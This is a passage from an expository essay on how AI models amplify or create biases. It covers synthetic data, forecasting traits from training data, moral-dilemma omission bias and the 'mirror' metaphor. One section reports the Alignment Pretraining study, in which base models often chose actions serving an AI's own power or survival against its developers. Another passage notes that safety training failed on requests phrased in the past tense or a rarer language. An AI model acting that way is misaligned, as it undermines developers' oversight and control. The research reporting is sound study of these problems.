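A small test with text supports the same conclusion. Qiao and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to summarise news and kept the outputs that best matched reference summaries of technology articles. On other topics, the resulting models did worse than models trained on randomly chosen outputs.

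### Bias passed between image and text models

Models can also change one another's outputs without any training. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) told one model, LLaVA-NeXT, to describe a photograph, concentrating on the person's emotion or activity. Another model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, then generated a new picture from the description.

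For photographs of happy faces from the RAF-DB collection, the share of women rose from 59% to 92%. The share of people who looked Asian fell from 16.4% to 0.7%, and the share aged 40 or over fell from 25% to 8%. In PHASE, a collection of everyday scenes, women's share of the pictures of dance and music rose from 23% to 66%.

The descriptions explain much of this. They usually called the subject "person" or "they" and seldom mentioned age or ethnicity, so the image generator filled in gender, age and ethnicity from its own defaults. Some of these defaults fit stereotypes, such as the link between women and emotion, but others do not, as women's share of the sports pictures also rose, from about 9% to 20%.

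The changes came from a single pass, and further passes altered the pictures little. In model collapse, by contrast, the distortion builds up over many rounds. The changes would become a training problem if a developer added the new pictures to a data set, since the generator's defaults would look like facts about happy people. The size of the shift is somewhat uncertain. The original photographs came with demographic labels, while LLaVA-NeXT labelled the generated pictures, so some of the difference may come from the change of labeller.

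### How closely this matches real training

Pretraining resembles accumulation more than replacement. People wrote most of the documents in Olmo 3's pretraining data, for example, so rare human content does not have to pass through a chain of models to reach the new one. Post-training can come much closer to replacement. Olmo 3 Think lost most of its variety while learning from two other models' answers. This is suggestive evidence from full-scale training, but it covers only one step from teacher to student.

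Developers also check synthetic data more carefully than most of these experiments did. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a process meant to imitate real development. It generates many candidate questions, selects those that target the current model's weaknesses, has a strong labeller answer them, and adds the question-answer pairs to all the earlier data. Each round trains a new model from the same base model, so errors can pass between rounds only through the data.

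Such checks protect correctness better than variety. A program that verifies the answer to a mathematics problem gives the same result whether or not the person in the problem is called Elias. The same paper defines model collapse as worse performance on new test examples, so a model that gives every character the same name has not collapsed by that definition if its scores do not fall. A filter that favors familiar writing could even speed up the loss of variety, in the way Qiao and colleagues describe.

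Text from the web is harder to control. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the known remedies assume a developer has control of the training loop, knowledge of which model wrote the text, or labels for it. Someone collecting web pages may have none of these.

Developers who generate their own data can choose the rates of some traits in advance. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which presents a synthetic data tool, cites NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas-USA, a set of invented people "aligned to real-world distributions". If a list like this determines who appears in each synthetic text, it also sets how many of the nurses are women. The generator's defaults still determine everything the list leaves out, including how the text portrays those nurses.

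## How far builders can predict which traits will grow

OpenAI found the reward that favoured goblins only after it had begun training GPT-5.5, and the new model kept the habit. A forecast would have let OpenAI avoid this. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan et al., 2026) describes three abilities that would show researchers were beginning to understand training. The first is to predict a property of the finished model before the run ends, and ideally before it starts. The second is to intervene, which means noticing an unwanted property during the run and changing the training in response. The third is to design training by choosing a property first and then building a procedure that reliably produces it.

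Each ability is harder than the one before. Builders could have any of them without understanding why a trait grows, since a curve fitted to past runs might be enough to predict it. Biderman and colleagues think research on social bias is further behind than research on memorisation, because most of it measures bias in finished models without predicting it in new ones.

### Why loss is easier to forecast

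Builders can already predict one quantity well, the loss, which is the average penalty per token in pretraining. When they increase model size, data and computation together, the loss falls along a power law, which appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. They can estimate a large model's loss by training a few small models and extending the line. They can also tell early on when a run is going wrong.

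In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues pointed out that this predictability doesn't extend to specific behaviours. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while the version with 13 billion got 8% and the one with 175 billion got 80%. They compared the loss to a season's average weather and a specific ability to the weather on one day, which varies much more.

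A model can amplify a trait with almost no change in its overall loss. Suppose one token in 100,000 determines whether an engineer is "he" or "she", and a model moves from the data's 70/30 split to 90/10. The average penalty on that token rises by about 0.15, so the overall loss rises by 0.0000015. If the loss is around 2, that is an increase of less than one part in a million, which no builder would notice.

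Some traits change gradually. In the models Ganguli and colleagues tested, the toxicity of the text rose smoothly with model size, so someone who had measured it in small models could have predicted it in larger ones. A harder problem is that people can use a language model for almost anything, so builders won't think of every trait they would need to measure.

Ganguli and colleagues gave models descriptions of defendants from Florida and asked whether each would reoffend, a task they think language models should never be given. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a commercial program for the same task. Among people who did not reoffend, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones when the description mentioned race, and 1.5 times as often when it didn't. The ratio for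 COMPAS was 1.92. The model made fewer of these errors than COMPAS for both groups, but its racial gap had grown with size on a task nobody had designed it for.

Results from small models can also give wrong predictions about larger ones. In *Echo Chamber*, the solution format that became dominant at 150 million parameters did not do so at 1 billion. Post-training makes prediction harder still, because a small difference in reward can have an exponential effect on a trait.

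### What share of women the training pictures need

Suppose a builder wants an image generator to show women in each occupation at the rate the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has measured. Biderman and colleagues ask what share of the training pictures should then show women. Using the target rate is not enough, and no known training method produces the desired result.

Captions are one reason a trait can be more or less common in a model's output than in its training data. Among the mechanics in Stable Diffusion's training data, captions stated the gender of 68% of the women and 30% of the men. If a prompt that doesn't mention gender draws only on pictures whose captions don't mention it either, a builder who wants half of the generated mechanics to be women would need women in about 69% of the training pictures of mechanics. Captions would then leave out gender for 32% of this larger group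 of women and 70% of the smaller group of men, which are roughly equal numbers of pictures.

Guidance changes the answer again. In the earlier example with coloured digits, it raised the share of red zeros from 90% to nearly 99% at w = 1. To get 90% red zeros, the builder would have to use only 75% in the data (and make 75% of the ones green):

0.75² / (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.90

With the usual Stable Diffusion setting, w = 6.5, the same data would give 99.97%. If the model recognised digits perfectly by shape, the result would stay at 75%. The right share therefore depends on the features the model learns to rely on, which the builder doesn't know before training, and on settings users choose afterwards. The number of sampling steps also matters.

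Surgeons were mostly men in Stable Diffusion's training sample, but some prompts produced pictures of mostly women. A theory that models only enlarge majorities could not have predicted this. A builder could still train a model, count how often a trait appears in its pictures, adjust the data and train again. This would be expensive at full scale, and the result might hold only for that model, those prompts and those settings.

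### Swapping pronouns

The most direct way to connect data with a trait is to train the same model twice and change only how often the trait appears. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a family of language models built for studying training, could do this because it had saved each model at many points and kept the exact order of its data. It repeated the last 7% of training, or 21 billion tokens, with every masculine pronoun replaced by a feminine one, using models of 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. For the 1.4-billion model, it also tried a longer swap over the last 21%.

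On WinoBias, which tests whether a model links occupations with stereotyped pronouns, preference for the stereotyped pronoun fell at every model size. The largest model ended up preferring the pronoun that went against the stereotype. Bias also fell on CrowS-Pairs, most clearly in the larger models, while general language ability hardly changed.

Since nothing else in the data differed, the pronouns must have caused the change. But the swap was extreme, and the experiment doesn't show how many pronouns a builder should change to reach a chosen rate. The results for model size also varied by test. *Pythia* infers from WinoBias that larger models are less stereotyped, but on CrowS-Pairs the larger models started out more biased.

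*Rewriting History* (2025) describes a narrower swap in a newer family of models, which changed the gender of pronouns only in documents that mentioned stereotyped professions. Bias fell at both model sizes, for jobs associated with men and those associated with women. It fell more in the 1-billion-parameter model, which had been more biased. Builders can therefore predict the direction of this effect fairly well, but still not its size.

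### When classifiers exaggerate

To learn when amplification happens, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) planted a bias of known strength in collections of small pictures (*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*). They divided the pictures into two classes and inverted more of one class than of the other, for example 80% of one and 20% of the other. They then trained a program to tell the classes apart. Inversion was not a certain sign of a picture's class, but it was a useful and very visible clue.

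The programs amplified the link at every strength between none and complete. Amplification was strongest early in training, when the programs relied on inversion because it was easier to recognise than the objects, and it declined as they learned to recognise the objects. Hall and colleagues then swapped the roles, so that the programs had to detect inversion and the object was the misleading clue. This time, the programs suppressed the bias early in training.

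In a further test, researchers blended a picture showing the class with one showing the group. The programs suppressed the bias when the group was hard to see and amplified it when the group was much easier to see than the class. This is one of the few rules a builder could apply in advance. For example, a portrait often reveals a person's gender more clearly than their job, so a program that labels jobs in portraits would risk amplifying gender bias.

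To apply the rule, a builder may have to measure how easily a program can recognise gender or race, and many companies avoid building such programs. The rule also comes from classifiers with two classes and two groups, so it may not hold for generators.

Very small and very large models both amplified the bias more than medium-sized ones. Amplification was lower when models had very little data, probably because they failed to learn the bias, and it also fell as data increased beyond a certain point. Minimising amplification took about three times as much regularisation (a restraint on the model's parameters) as maximising accuracy, so a builder who tunes a model only for accuracy may miss a fairer version.

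### Stories about AI in the training data

The pretraining data of language models contains a lot of text about AI, including stories about machines that deceive people or refuse to be switched off. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether such text makes a model more likely to behave that way. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. The first version learned from ordinary data. For the second, they used a list of blocked terms to remove documents about AI, which flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. The other two learned from the ordinary data plus about 1% of synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The systems made harmful choices in one set of documents and acceptable choices in the other.

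They then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning that it served the AI's own power or survival against its developers' intentions. The table shows the percentage of misaligned choices before post-training. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first results column, but not those in the second.

| Training data | Situations covered by the synthetic documents | Other situations |
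|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Harmful choices added | 51 | 40 |
| Acceptable choices added | 9 | 6 |

The good examples had a large effect that extended to new situations. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Random choices would give 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% could mean that the model became indifferent, and the rate did not rise in the other situations. Removing text about AI did lower the rate, but the removed text also included neutral and technical discussion.

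All four versions then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. With a system prompt that asked for good behaviour, the version with acceptable choices gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary version. The version with harmful choices now did better than the ordinary one, although it had done worse before post-training, so a builder who had forecast the final ranking from the base models would have been wrong. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model which has seen more bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it.

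The results are more encouraging for intervening late. When the researchers added synthetic text showing acceptable choices only in a short extra stage at the end of pretraining, the misalignment rate after post-training was 15.2%. It was 13.2% when they added such text throughout, which took about ten times as much of it. A builder could thus correct an existing base model without starting again, though average performance on seven tests of ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

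Each full run took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip, so there was only one run per version, and some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The scenarios are also multiple-choice questions, which measure the action a model selects. A model that acts on its own over many steps might behave differently.

### Forecasting a trait from the data

Experiments like these are too expensive to repeat for every trait. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic proposed a cheaper way to predict how fine-tuning data will change a model's traits, using persona vectors. A model represents each text internally as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers collect answers that show a trait, such as flattery, and answers that don't. The persona vector v is the difference between the average activations of the two sets.

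To check a data set, they take each example answer and the model's own answer to the same question, and measure how far each lies in the direction of the vector. This step is called projection. The forecast is the average difference over n examples:

D = (1/n) Σ (a_example − a_own) · v / |v|

If the example answers have an average projection of 3 and the model's own answers average 1, D is 2, and training will probably increase the trait. The comparison with the model's own answers matters because training on flattering examples does little to change a model that already flatters as much.

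The internal directions for some traits seem to form long before post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took vectors for "evil" from 14 points in a base model's pretraining and applied them to a post-trained version of Olmo 3. The vector taken at 210 billion tokens had no clear effect, but every vector taken at 2.9 trillion tokens or later made the answers significantly more evil. The vector from 6 trillion tokens had the largest effect, 19.9 points on the judge's scale, while the one from 13.1 trillion had an effect of only 7.0 points. Applying a vector changes a model's behaviour directly, so these results don't test whether builders can predict traits from training data.

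Builders can use a persona vector to predict growth only in a trait that someone has already named, and few people would have thought to make one for goblins. Bhalla and colleagues developed a method that finds traits without anyone naming them first. They use a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks activations into many separate features, each tending to respond to a recognisable concept. They group related features and compare how active each group is in the preferred and rejected answers in preference data. If a group is more active in the preferred answers, they forecast that the corresponding trait will grow.

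They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with Olmo 3's preference data. Forecasts for the data as a whole accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the features changed after training (R² = 0.9). Forecasts for particular kinds of prompt accounted for 58%, though each kind often made up only about 0.1% of the data. The method also detected that the data favoured answering unsafe requests, and the trained model scored lower on safety. As forecast, the model also accepted users' doubtful theories of physics more readily.

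This is the strongest evidence so far that builders can forecast traits from preference data. A high R² means that predicted and actual changes lie close to a straight line, so the forecasts help rank traits but don't give the final rate of any one trait. Bhalla and colleagues measured the changes on prompts from the same data set, so the forecasts may be less accurate for other requests. Reinforcement learning is harder to check in advance because the model writes the answers during training. OpenAI did a similar check by comparing rewarded answers with and without goblins, but too late to forecast the trait.

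A forecast also makes it possible to intervene. If s(y) measures how strongly an answer y shows an unwanted trait, the builder can subtract it from the reward:

r′(y) = r(y) − λ · s(y)

Here λ sets the strength of the correction. If the original reward includes a bonus of λ · s(y) for the trait, the correction cancels it and removes the incentive to make the trait more common. Bhalla and colleagues used this and other methods on formatting habits, including bold type, emoji and long dashes. Correcting the reward, or leaving the relevant tokens out of training, most consistently returned the habits to their earlier rates and usually preserved accuracy. How well these two methods worked depended heavily on the program that detected the habit.

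### Forecasting from the base model

Builders can also try to make predictions from the base model. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tried to use what a model could do before reinforcement learning to predict what the training would achieve. The task used strings of five digits and two operations, one that moved the first digit to the end and one that added three to the first digit. Each problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both kinds.

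Qu first taught three small models to do each operation separately, which they did almost perfectly. Qu also gave some copies 100 examples that combined the operations. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one try.

| | Separate operations only: before | After reinforcement learning | With 100 combined examples: before | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0 | 6.4 | 45.2 |
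| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 47.6 | 54.8 | 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0 | 4.6 | 31.1 |

All the models that sometimes solved a whole problem before training improved. Three others knew both operations separately but solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 tries each before training. Nobody could have predicted from these measurements that Gemma would improve when the other two did not. Qu later found that Gemma had solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries each. A few lucky answers in those 128,000 tries may have been enough for Gemma to start learning.

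The same could happen with a verbal habit. A word that a base model almost never uses might appear in a few rewarded answers in one run and in none in another. But Qu studied skills, which the reward favoured directly. To forecast a habit, a builder would also need to know whether the reward happened to favour it.

Memorisation has proved easier to predict. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) shows that a program can use the base model, the new data set and the results of one earlier fine-tuning run to forecast which passages a model will memorise. Some of these passages are already nearly familiar to the base model, while others are new but easy to learn. The program also works for subjects, model families and model sizes it was not trained on. The share of memorised passages follows a power law in model size, as the loss does.

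Memorisation has the advantage of an exact definition. A passage counts as memorised if the model, given 50 tokens, produces the next 50 without an error. Stereotypes have no such definition, and different tests for them often disagree. The forecasts also cover only fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues list the same question about pretraining as an open problem, though they cite evidence that partly trained versions of a large model predict its final memorisation better than smaller finished models do.

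### Explaining the finished model

A complete explanation of how a model works might make forecasts easier, but some leading research groups no longer treat it as their main goal. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. The team now concentrates more on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and anticipating how training will shape a model. One reason is a concern that, as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, people will catch fewer problems by reading what they write. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

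Cammarata is more optimistic, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most of the individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. He thinks many neurons looked incoherent in early studies because the models were flawed and the tools were weak. He presents this as a working hypothesis. Even if he is right, builders would need more than an understanding of a finished model's neurons to predict which ones a new data set will strengthen.

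### The case for fixing traits afterwards

Many engineers and safety researchers think builders can manage without forecasts because they can test a finished model, find the unwanted traits and remove them with more training or filters. This approach has produced the models that more than a billion people use, and a company about to release a product can't wait for a theory of training. Biderman and colleagues accept that short-term fixes are often necessary.

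Several results support the engineers' view. Supervised fine-tuning on people's survey answers brought the variety of models' answers closer to the human level, without anyone needing to predict the effects of pretraining first. Removing the preference pairs that seemed responsible for an unwanted behaviour in OLMo 2 made that behaviour much rarer. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, including harmful stories throughout pretraining left no lasting disadvantage after post-training.

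But some models that received such stories only late in pretraining stayed more misaligned after post-training. Good examples in pretraining also had a lasting benefit that post-training did not fully give the ordinary version. Fixes can also fail under slightly different conditions. Biderman and colleagues cite studies in which safety training weakened after further training on harmless data, or failed when users phrased requests in the past tense or in a less common language. A fix can also remove something useful. After Google Photos labelled Black people as gorillas, Google stopped the program from recognising primates, and more than a decade later it still can't identify a gorilla.

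Fixing a trait afterwards works best when people notice it and builders can count it, as with goblins. Dialect prejudice is harder to fix because raters can't see it in any single answer. Forecasts from preference data could miss it too, because they show which traits the next round of training is likely to change, and the new data may not affect a prejudice the base model already has.

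## Whether "mirror" describes what models do

People often respond to evidence of bias in a model by saying that the model merely mirrors its training data. They also call models mirrors of society or of their users. Each of these three claims needs different evidence.

Retraining a model can test whether it reflects its data. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned language models on tweets by American partisans, and the models took on the biases in the tweets. A model that reflects its data doesn't necessarily reflect society, because people don't write about things in proportion to how often they happen. It is also unclear which society a model should reflect. In *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, Dolan (2026) reports on a study in which language models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of other nations.

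The idea of a system as a mirror of its user comes partly from research on recommendation systems, which choose videos or products based on what a person has liked before. *Through the Looking-Glass* (Cortiñas-Lorenzo, Lindley and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work that compares using such a system to looking into a mirror instead of out of a window. A chatbot is a mirror in this sense when it repeats its user's opinions.

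### Vallor's backward-facing mirror

The best-known version of the metaphor comes from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who argues in *The AI Mirror* (2024) that AI reflects humanity's past, including the errors and biases people are trying to escape. She considers all technologies mirrors because people build their values into them, but thinks AI amplifies those values in a way other technologies do not.

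Vallor's argument starts with the training data, which records what people have already said and done. She calls the training algorithms "mathematically guaranteed to reproduce the unsustainable patterns of the past" (quoted in *The AI Mirror*, Stanford Social Innovation Review's review of her book). People who rely on AI to understand themselves may then mistake this record for the limits of what they can become. Vallor compares them to Narcissus, who starved while gazing at his reflection. She thinks the greatest danger is that people will forget their own agency, creativity and capacity for care.

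Evidence that models distort their data doesn't refute this argument, because the mirrors Vallor describes are flawed. But "mathematically guaranteed" is too strong. Pretraining pushes a model towards the patterns in its data, while reinforcement learning can reward an answer no matter how rare it was in that data. Abdulsalam and colleagues found that a model trained with reinforcement learning produced solutions that the earlier model had not produced in 1,024 tries. Vallor is mainly concerned with values, though, and a model that finds a new way to simplify a circuit can still repeat old prejudices.

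### Looking-glasses, blurry copies and amplifiers

Cortiñas-Lorenzo and colleagues prefer the metaphor of Lewis Carroll's looking-glass, because it reflects and distorts at once, often without the viewer noticing. They were writing about workplace software. For example, a program that searches a company's documents to find its experts may overlook someone who rarely writes things down. Colleagues may then underestimate that person, who may start to doubt their own contribution.

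The science fiction writer Ted Chiang suggested another metaphor in a 2023 essay for *The New Yorker*, *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*. A JPEG file saves space by discarding some of a picture's detail. Chiang recalls a Xerox photocopier that saved space by storing similar-looking parts of a page only once. When a German construction company copied a floor plan with rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, the copy labelled all three as 14.13. The mistake was easy to miss because the numbers were legible. Chiang likens ChatGPT's plausible falsehoods to this mistake, and training models on their own outputs to making photocopies of photocopies.

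This image fits pretraining well, because the penalty described in the first section also measures how much space a text would take up if the model compressed it. The photocopier can also illustrate amplification, since the number 14.13 appeared on one room in the original and three in the copy. But the image doesn't explain why Olmo 3 amplifies "lighthouse" and suppresses "conductor", two words that were about equally common in its post-training stories.

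A language model can increase one trait and suppress another. Calling the model an amplifier at least allows for the increase, but an audio amplifier makes every part of a sound louder by about the same factor.

Members of the public seldom use any of these images. Between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked a representative sample of more than 12,000 Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like". They sorted most of the answers into 20 groups. Tools and brains were the most common, at 10% each. Mirrors made up 4% (419 answers) and became less common during the study (correlation with time −0.70), while comparisons to teachers and friends became more common. The mirror group included a "distorted mirror" and an echo chamber, so some respondents also doubted that the reflection was accurate. None of the 20 groups was about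 amplifiers or compressed pictures.

### The case against the mirror

Marin-Llobet and colleagues reject the mirror metaphor, arguing that models amplify human bias, develop biases absent from their training data, and become more biased with each generation.

They write that effects in models are typically "exaggerated relative to the training data and the humans who produced it", and cite five studies, none of which compares a model with its training data. Hofmann and colleagues compared models' covert prejudice about dialect with stereotypes people reported in surveys, and Bianchi and colleagues compared generated pictures with employment statistics. A third study examined GPT-4o, whose training data are secret.

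The fourth, *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (Lehr, Lothe and Banaji, 2026), found that models judged people's character from their faces and that, for competence, the effect was larger than in human participants. The difference remained when the models rated faces from 1 to 9 instead of choosing between two. Lehr and colleagues recommend repeating the tests without telling the model to rely on its instincts when uncertain, since that instruction may encourage it to use the face.

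### Moral dilemmas and the preference for inaction

The fifth study, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), also compares models with people, but adds evidence about why they differ. It tested omission bias, the tendency to prefer doing nothing even when acting would have equally good or better results.

In one study, 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chatbot version of Llama 3.1) responded to 22 dilemmas. In 13 of them, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, a moral rule conflicted with the option that would do the most good. The other nine, such as whether to save water in a drought, set self-interest against the common good. In the problems about the common good, the models were more altruistic than the human participants. In the moral dilemmas, the models preferred inaction more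 strongly than the participants did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

A second experiment, with 474 people, reworded the dilemmas to separate a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no". Suppose someone is in a meeting when a roommate needs help. Answering "no" to "Do you leave the meeting?" means staying, but answering "no" to "Do you stay in the meeting?" means leaving. Most of the models leaned towards "no", so rewording the question could reverse their advice.

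Cheung and colleagues then adapted everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and compared the models with another 491 people. The difference between the two forms of the question was 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 for the models, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*.

404 Media also gives figures for the preference for inaction in questions about helping others. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. Someone in a meeting would therefore get mixed advice about leaving to help a roommate, while someone already with the roommate would almost always get advice to stay.

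The word "amplify" in the paper's title fits only some of these results. In the first experiment, people preferred inaction, and the models amplified that preference. In the everyday dilemmas, people showed almost no such preference, so the models had little to amplify. The models' tendency to answer "no" also had no clear human counterpart.

### Where the preference came from

In a final experiment, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that the chatbot version strongly preferred both inaction and "no", but the base model did not. Neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on people's answers in psychology experiments.

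The base model's result would be weak evidence on its own, because a model that answers such questions almost at random will also seem unbiased. Centaur strengthens the case by showing that fine-tuning doesn't always produce these biases and that the choice of training examples matters. But the comparison covers only one family of models and can't show whether the biases arose during supervised fine-tuning or preference training.

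Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the biases came from training the model to do what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot. He also said that asking people to rate answers is not enough to detect such biases. As with dialect prejudice, a rater who judges answers to one prompt at a time can't see how they differ from answers to another.

If Maier is right, the biases came from behaviour that developers and raters encouraged, and cleaning the pretraining data would probably not have removed them. The mirror metaphor would then be misleading here, even though the model learned from people throughout.

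### An amplifier also needs a baseline

A defender of the "mirror" description can reply that a model that recommends inaction more often than people do may still recommend it less often than the text it learned from. Similarly, Stable Diffusion's pictures of managers showed a higher proportion of men than there is among real managers, but a lower proportion than in the training pictures.

Text can differ from survey answers because people write mostly about situations they find difficult or unusual, and a few people write far more than the rest. Even comparing a model's output with its training data needs care, as the corrected figures for Stable Diffusion showed.

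This reply weakens the claim that models exaggerate their data, but it doesn't show that they copy the data accurately. For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can check either claim. The comparison with people can still help someone decide whether to ask a chatbot or a friend for advice.

### Biases about groups that don't exist

A bias towards an invented group can't come from text about that group. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had language models play a hiring game with candidates from artificial groups. The four kinds of job combined high or low warmth with high or low competence. After each choice, the model was told whether the candidate had succeeded. In the main experiment, every candidate had the same 90% chance of success in every job.

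Stratification is a measure of how sharply the groups were separated into different kinds of job. It was 0.25 under random assignment, 0.84 for people playing the same game, and 1.39 on average for the most advanced models.

The separation begins by chance. If the first candidate from one group succeeds in a caring job, the model has a reason to choose that group again, and it may never try the other groups, which would have done equally well. A model that keeps choosing the same group for a kind of job until someone fails will make ten such choices in a row on average if the success rate is 90%, but only 1.1 if it is 10%. Consistent with this explanation, lowering the rate to 10% generally reduced stratification, especially when the models reasoned before choosing. Llama 4 Maverick scored 1.23 when it answered directly and 0.31 when it reasoned first.

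Wu and colleagues also gave the groups different success rates, from 75% to 90% depending on the job, and later asked two models which group was best at each job. The models were right 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four groups. This is weaker evidence of poor judgement than it seems, because forty rounds of hiring average only 2.5 trials for each of the 16 combinations of group and job, far too few to tell 75% from 90% reliably. Doubling the rounds didn't help, but five trials per combination are still too few.

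Telling the models to be fair had limited effects. Adding diversity to the stated goal worked much better, and brought nearly every model except Gemini below the scores of both random assignment and people with the same goal. More information about the candidates also helped. In a version about resettling refugees, adding age and education lowered the average score by 0.70, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. Wu and colleagues warn that requiring diversity can reduce the number of successful placements when groups really differ in their success rates, for example because of education.

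They conclude that models are "not merely passive mirrors of human social biases". The result does show that models can do more than repeat prejudices about existing groups. But people made the same mistake in the game, so the models may have learned from human writing to generalise from a few cases, then applied that habit to new groups. An ordinary amplifier is no better a comparison, because there was no initial bias to amplify. The game is more like audio feedback, in which a microphone too close to its own loudspeaker can turn a faint noise into a howl.

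Marin-Llobet and colleagues give one other example of a bias absent from the data, a 2025 study by Walter Laurito and colleagues in which language models preferred text written by language models. They think training data are unlikely to explain this preference. But recent training data contain a lot of chatbot writing, and models may also have learned to prefer familiar, fluent text, which chatbots produce. Either could explain the preference even if no one had written that AI text is better.

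*Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) argues that models can imitate biased behaviour even when the text correctly labels it as biased. A model that does this reflects the text's words but misses their meaning. In four studies of economic choices, GPT-4o and Qwen followed the crowd even when the prompt made clear that the crowd's behaviour didn't reflect people's actual preferences. The paper warns that scientific papers about biases could become self-fulfilling prophecies, at least for language models.

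### Are later models worse?

In the hiring game, newer and larger models separated the groups more sharply, even though advanced models did better on standard bias tests. This supports the claim that bias grows with each generation. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw stronger conclusions from early results. But two of the other studies that Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite compared models by size rather than by generation, and the four generations of Qwen models discussed earlier showed no general rise in bias.

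*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the work on moral dilemmas, found the opposite pattern with model size. It gave eight models two versions of each of 218 dilemmas. In the first version of a dilemma about an injured deer, a friend is waiting for permission to kill it painlessly. In the second, the friend will kill it unless someone objects. A model that answers "no" both times leaves the deer suffering in the first version by not giving permission, and lets it die in the second by not objecting. The table gives the percentage of dilemmas in which each model answered "no" to both versions.

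| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 55.0 (12B) | 29.8 (27B) |
| Llama 3.1 | 49.1 (8B) | 11.0 (70B) |
| Qwen3.5 | 27.4 (9B) | 16.5 (27B) |

Lee and colleagues call this omission bias, but "no" meant inaction in both versions, so the test can't distinguish a preference for inaction from a habit of saying "no". They also chose dilemmas on which simulated philosophers disagreed, which raised the average rate from about 17% to 30%. Neither problem explains why the larger model did better in all three families. A model with a low score can still have the opposite bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, said "no" to both versions in only 6.3% of the dilemmas but "yes" to both in 22.7%.

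*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025) also found no steady trend. It tested 52 models on choices a self-driving car might face, such as whom to spare in a crash, and newer versions were not consistently closer to human judgements. The study measured agreement with people rather than bias, but its results are another reason to doubt that models change in one direction with each generation.

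### When people copy the model

Marin-Llobet and colleagues add that bias can pass from models to people. They describe hiring experiments by Kyra Wilson and colleagues in which participants worked with a biased AI system. When the bias was moderate, participants mirrored the system's racial preferences almost exactly. They resisted only when the bias was extreme.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that decisions influenced by AI enter the data for the next model, so that biases compound. The hiring experiments support only the first step, that AI influences decisions. Proskurina and colleagues found that gender gaps can widen when a small model learns repeatedly from generated text, but no one in that experiment made decisions that fed back into the data.

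### What each image implies about remedies

The choice of metaphor can affect which remedies people support. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which people who read a description of crime as a "virus" were more likely to favour rehabilitation than those who read a description of it as a "beast".

Calling a model a mirror of its data suggests that the remedy is to clean the data, and much of the responsibility then seems to fall on the people who wrote them. Changing the data can work, as when researchers swapped the pronouns in *Pythia*'s training text. But the developer chose the data and the later training, so the metaphor can make the developer's decisions look like facts about the sources. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* adds that balanced data can help with social biases but are less useful for cognitive ones, which are pervasive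 in language. Some mental shortcuts also work well, so developers would have to decide which ones to keep.

Calling a model a mirror of society makes changing society seem more important than changing the model. Vallor's version of the metaphor usefully reminds people that they need not accept the past as a guide to the future, but it is misleading if it suggests that a fairer society would automatically produce fairer models. Old text would remain in the data, and a chatbot showed the preference for inaction even though people answering everyday dilemmas hardly did. Calling the model a mirror of the user shifts responsibility again, to the person writing the prompt, who usually can't see how different wording would have changed the answer.

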